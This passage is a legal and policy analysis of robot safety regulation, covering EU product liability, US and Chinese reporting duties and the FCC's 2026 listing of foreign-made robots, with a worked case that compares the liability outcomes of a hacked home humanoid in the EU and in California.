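A home robot outside the Machinery Regulation might still come under the AI Act through EU radio-equipment law. But the Act's rules for high-risk AI built into products don't apply until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification omnibus packages*.

| EU law | What it adds | When it applies |
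|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Reports of deaths and serious injuries from consumer products | Since 13 December 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Reports of exploited flaws | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Easier claims over software and missing updates | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Evidence of tampering, and logs | From 20 January 2027 |
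| Cyber Resilience Act, design and updates | Secure design and a period of security updates | From 11 December 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Duties that reflect the AI Act, including incident reports | Commission must adopt them by 2 August 2028 |

### Reports in the United States and China

An American employer must report a work-related death to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within eight hours. It has 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission. The employer may know nothing about the robot's software, and the maker has no matching duty to send its data.

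A maker, importer or shop must report a consumer product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a seriously hazardous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The second ground doesn't require a defect, so a maker that failed to report an injury just because a hacker caused it would risk breaking the law. The law generally restricts publication of these reports, so they would do little to help outside researchers count attacks.

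Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, but no such order exists for humanoids. An order that covered every injury and required the maker to save the robot's data would help investigators more than the present rules do.

China's rules matter abroad because Chinese companies make most humanoids. Since September 2021, its *Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities of Network Products* have required makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. People who discover a flaw may not share unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The rules push makers to fix flaws promptly, but the Chinese government may learn about a flaw before foreign owners do. China's Civil Code also makes a producer liable for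 added harm if it discovers a defect after sale and fails to act in time.

### The American listing of foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises electronic devices for sale in the United States, placed foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" on its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models can no longer get the authorisation they need for import or sale. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) quotes the government's reasons, including the risk that hostile actors could spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The government cited UniPwn, the Go1 backdoor and the hacking of thousands of home robots.

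The listing covers many robots besides humanoids. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a covered robot moves over the ground, weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any dock, and has sensors, a network connection and software that controls it. Many robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers meet that definition, but fixed factory arms, medical devices, cars and drones do not.

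A robot counts as foreign-made unless it was manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the company's nationality is irrelevant, so an American company that builds its humanoid in China faces the same ban as a Chinese one. The underlying procurement rule waives the parts test for ordinary off-the-shelf products, according to Morrison Foerster. If that waiver also applies here, final manufacture in the United States might be enough for a mass-market robot to count as domestic.

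The US defence department, now called the Department of War, can exempt a model or a class of robots. Applications are due by 1 January 2028, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* reports that the first approvals, on 9 September, covered four Husqvarna lawnmowers.

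China called the listing protectionism. Its commerce ministry warned that the ban would destabilise trade with the United States and disrupt global supply chains, and threatened to retaliate, according to *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026). The foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching national security too far. Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* welcomes the listing and calls it mainly a security measure, but gives the charge of protectionism some support by describing "a protected commercial market" for American manufacturers. Applicants for an exemption must say how many people they will hire and how much factory space they will add in the United States.

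### What the listing does for security

The listing does reduce the serious risk that a hostile government could pressure a maker into misusing its control over its robots. A maker can send commands or new software to every robot in its fleet. If fewer new foreign robots entered American homes and warehouses, such a government could reach fewer machines.

But a robot's place of manufacture is a poor indicator of its security. An American-made humanoid could have the same Bluetooth flaw as a Unitree robot and face no restriction under the listing. As Sidley explains, the test for "foreign-produced" is based on manufacturing and the cost of parts, and the origin of the software matters only if a maker asks for an exemption. A robot assembled in Texas mostly from American parts could run software written abroad and receive commands from a foreign cloud service without counting as foreign-produced.

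Even the exemption process may not examine security closely. The application doesn't ask about a product's security measures, according to FindLaw's summary of findings by the technology reporter Sean Hollister. The Department of War will still assess whether a product threatens national security, Morrison Foerster notes, so officials could ask for more information. They could require an independent attempt to break into each model and its cloud service, and publish whether the model passed.

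The listing also lets shops keep selling models authorised before it took effect, and owners keep using them, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). It doesn't affect purchases by the federal government, even though it is a national security measure. Cleary's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reports that a House defence bill has a section aimed at humanoids from foreign adversaries.

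The listing alone would have made existing robots less safe, because FCC rules would have blocked makers from sending them security updates. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifted that block the same day, until at least 1 January 2029. Consumer Reports warns that updates might stop after that date, though the government could extend the waiver. Fixing some flaws also requires new hardware, such as an emergency stop with its own wiring, which the general waiver doesn't cover. In October the FCC allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

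K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40. Forty is plenty for one laboratory, but the change could also make new foreign models harder to obtain for independent security testing. An exemption for security researchers would avoid this.

### Who pays in Europe?

In his June article, Barez asks whether blame for an injury should fall on the person who gave the command, the company that built the robot's body or the company that trained its AI model. He notes that product liability and consumer law are untested for such robots. The EU's new Product Liability Directive resolves part of his question.

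The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules that apply to a robot depend on when that individual unit was first supplied, so one that reached a shop in November 2026 falls under the old rules even if a customer buys it in January 2027. Member states have to pass their own laws to carry out the directive, and if a state is late, courts and families could be uncertain about which rules apply.

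Under the new rules, a victim has to show that a defect caused the harm but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Software, including an AI model that runs in the cloud, counts as a product. The company that supplied a defective model can therefore be liable alongside the robot's maker. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim's family can claim from the importer.

A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

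- the maker fails to disclose the evidence
- the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use

A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. They matter most when a robot's records are incomplete or only its maker can interpret them.

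The maker can't avoid liability by showing that the robot was safe when sold if the defect came from a missing security update that the maker could have supplied. Its liability also isn't reduced because a third party helped to cause the harm, and the directive's introduction gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. The 1985 directive already had the third-party rule, but it did not clearly cover software and had no comparable rules on evidence or updates.

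### Who pays in California?

California also holds makers strictly liable for defective products, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a victim shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The victim can also sue for negligence, for example if the maker knew about a danger and failed to repair the product. Importers and shops can be liable too.

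A maker would probably argue that the hacker's crime broke the causal link between the robot's design and the death. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), a teenager threw a lump of concrete through a truck's windscreen and severely injured the driver. An appeal court held that the crime would not clear the truck's maker of liability if the general risk of objects hitting the windscreen was foreseeable. A maker that had received a report explaining how to hijack its robot would struggle to argue that a hijacking was unforeseeable.

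Since January 2026, California law has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This matters when the AI model causes a robot to do something harmful that nobody ordered. A victim's family would still have to prove the rest of its claim. California also requires "reasonable" security features in connected devices, but only government lawyers can enforce that law.

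### A worked case

Suppose a couple buy an imported home humanoid in June 2027. In August a researcher tells the maker about a flaw that gives anyone nearby root access, then publishes it in September. The maker still has no fix in November, when a stranger uses the flaw to make the robot strike a visiting neighbour, who dies. In the California version, the FCC had authorised the model before July 2026. American shops could still sell it, and the maker could send a security update.

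| | In an EU country | In California |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Faces a homicide charge and owes damages, if the police find them | The same, with a further charge for breaking into a computer |
| Maker | Probably liable in full for the defect and the missing update | Probably liable, but may pay only part of the family's non-financial losses |
| Owners | Liable only if careless under national law | Liable only if negligent |
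| Neighbour's family | Can seek disclosure and use the presumptions, generally within three years | Can demand the maker's records once it sues, generally within two years |

The European family's easiest argument would be that the robot broke a safety rule that applied when it was placed on the market, because the court must then presume that it was defective. The Cyber Resilience Act's design rules start on 11 December 2027, so a robot placed on the market in June doesn't have to meet them. The Machinery Regulation's rule about foreseeable attacks would apply only if the robot counts as machinery. If the family couldn't show that the robot broke that rule, they would have to show that people are entitled to expect a maker to fix a published flaw that lets strangers control a robot's arms. That argument should be strong, but no court appears to have decided it.

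The owners did nothing wrong in this version, because they had no update to install. If the maker had released one in October and the owners had ignored it, the maker still could not reduce what it owed the neighbour's family under EU law, because the owners are third parties. If the robot had killed one of the owners instead of the neighbour, an EU court could reduce or refuse compensation. In California, the owners' carelessness could reduce the maker's share of some losses, whichever of them was killed. Automatic security updates would avoid much of this dispute.

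### How "fault" or "attack" changes the outcome

In California, how a death is labeled can change what the maker pays. Everyone responsible for a death can be made to pay all of the financial losses, such as lost income, but each owes only its own percentage of non-financial losses, such as the loss of companionship. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man sued a bar after he was assaulted in its parking lot. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker and 20% to the bar, and the court held the bar liable for only 20% of the non-financial losses.

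Suppose a jury values the neighbour's death at $2 million in financial losses and $8 million in non-financial ones. If it finds only a software defect, the maker pays all $10 million. If it finds an attack and assigns 60% of the responsibility to the attacker, the maker pays

$2 million + 0.4 × $8 million = $5.2 million

The family can claim the other $4.8 million only from the attacker, who may be unknown or have no money. *Weidenfeller* concerned a careless bar, not a defective product, so a court might treat a robot maker differently. In the EU, awards for non-financial harm are often smaller, but the maker could not reduce its payment to the family because the attacker was also at fault.

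| Official finding | Maker in the EU | Maker in California | Likely warning to other owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Liable | Liable for all losses | About the fault, but not about an attacker |
| Attack through the unrepaired flaw | Probably liable for all losses | Probably liable, but perhaps for less | In the EU, a notice to affected users |
| Attack with a stolen password and no defect | Probably not liable | Probably not liable | None, unless the maker chooses to give one |
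| Cause not established | Liable if the family shows that a defect is likely and the maker can't rebut it | Harder for the family to win | Perhaps none |

These rules give makers different reasons to blame a hacker. A Californian maker may save money by blaming any hacker. A European maker gains little if the hacker used a known flaw, but could avoid liability entirely if the hacker stole a well-protected password. An American family might prefer a finding of "fault" because the maker would then pay all the damages, even if that meant the police stopped looking for a killer. But a finding of "attack" may let the family claim from a public fund for victims of violent crime.

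A death can also fit both labels, defect and attack, when an intruder uses a flaw that the maker should have repaired. An official form should ask separately whether the robot had a defect and whether anyone interfered with it, so that finding a defect gives nobody a reason to skip the second question.
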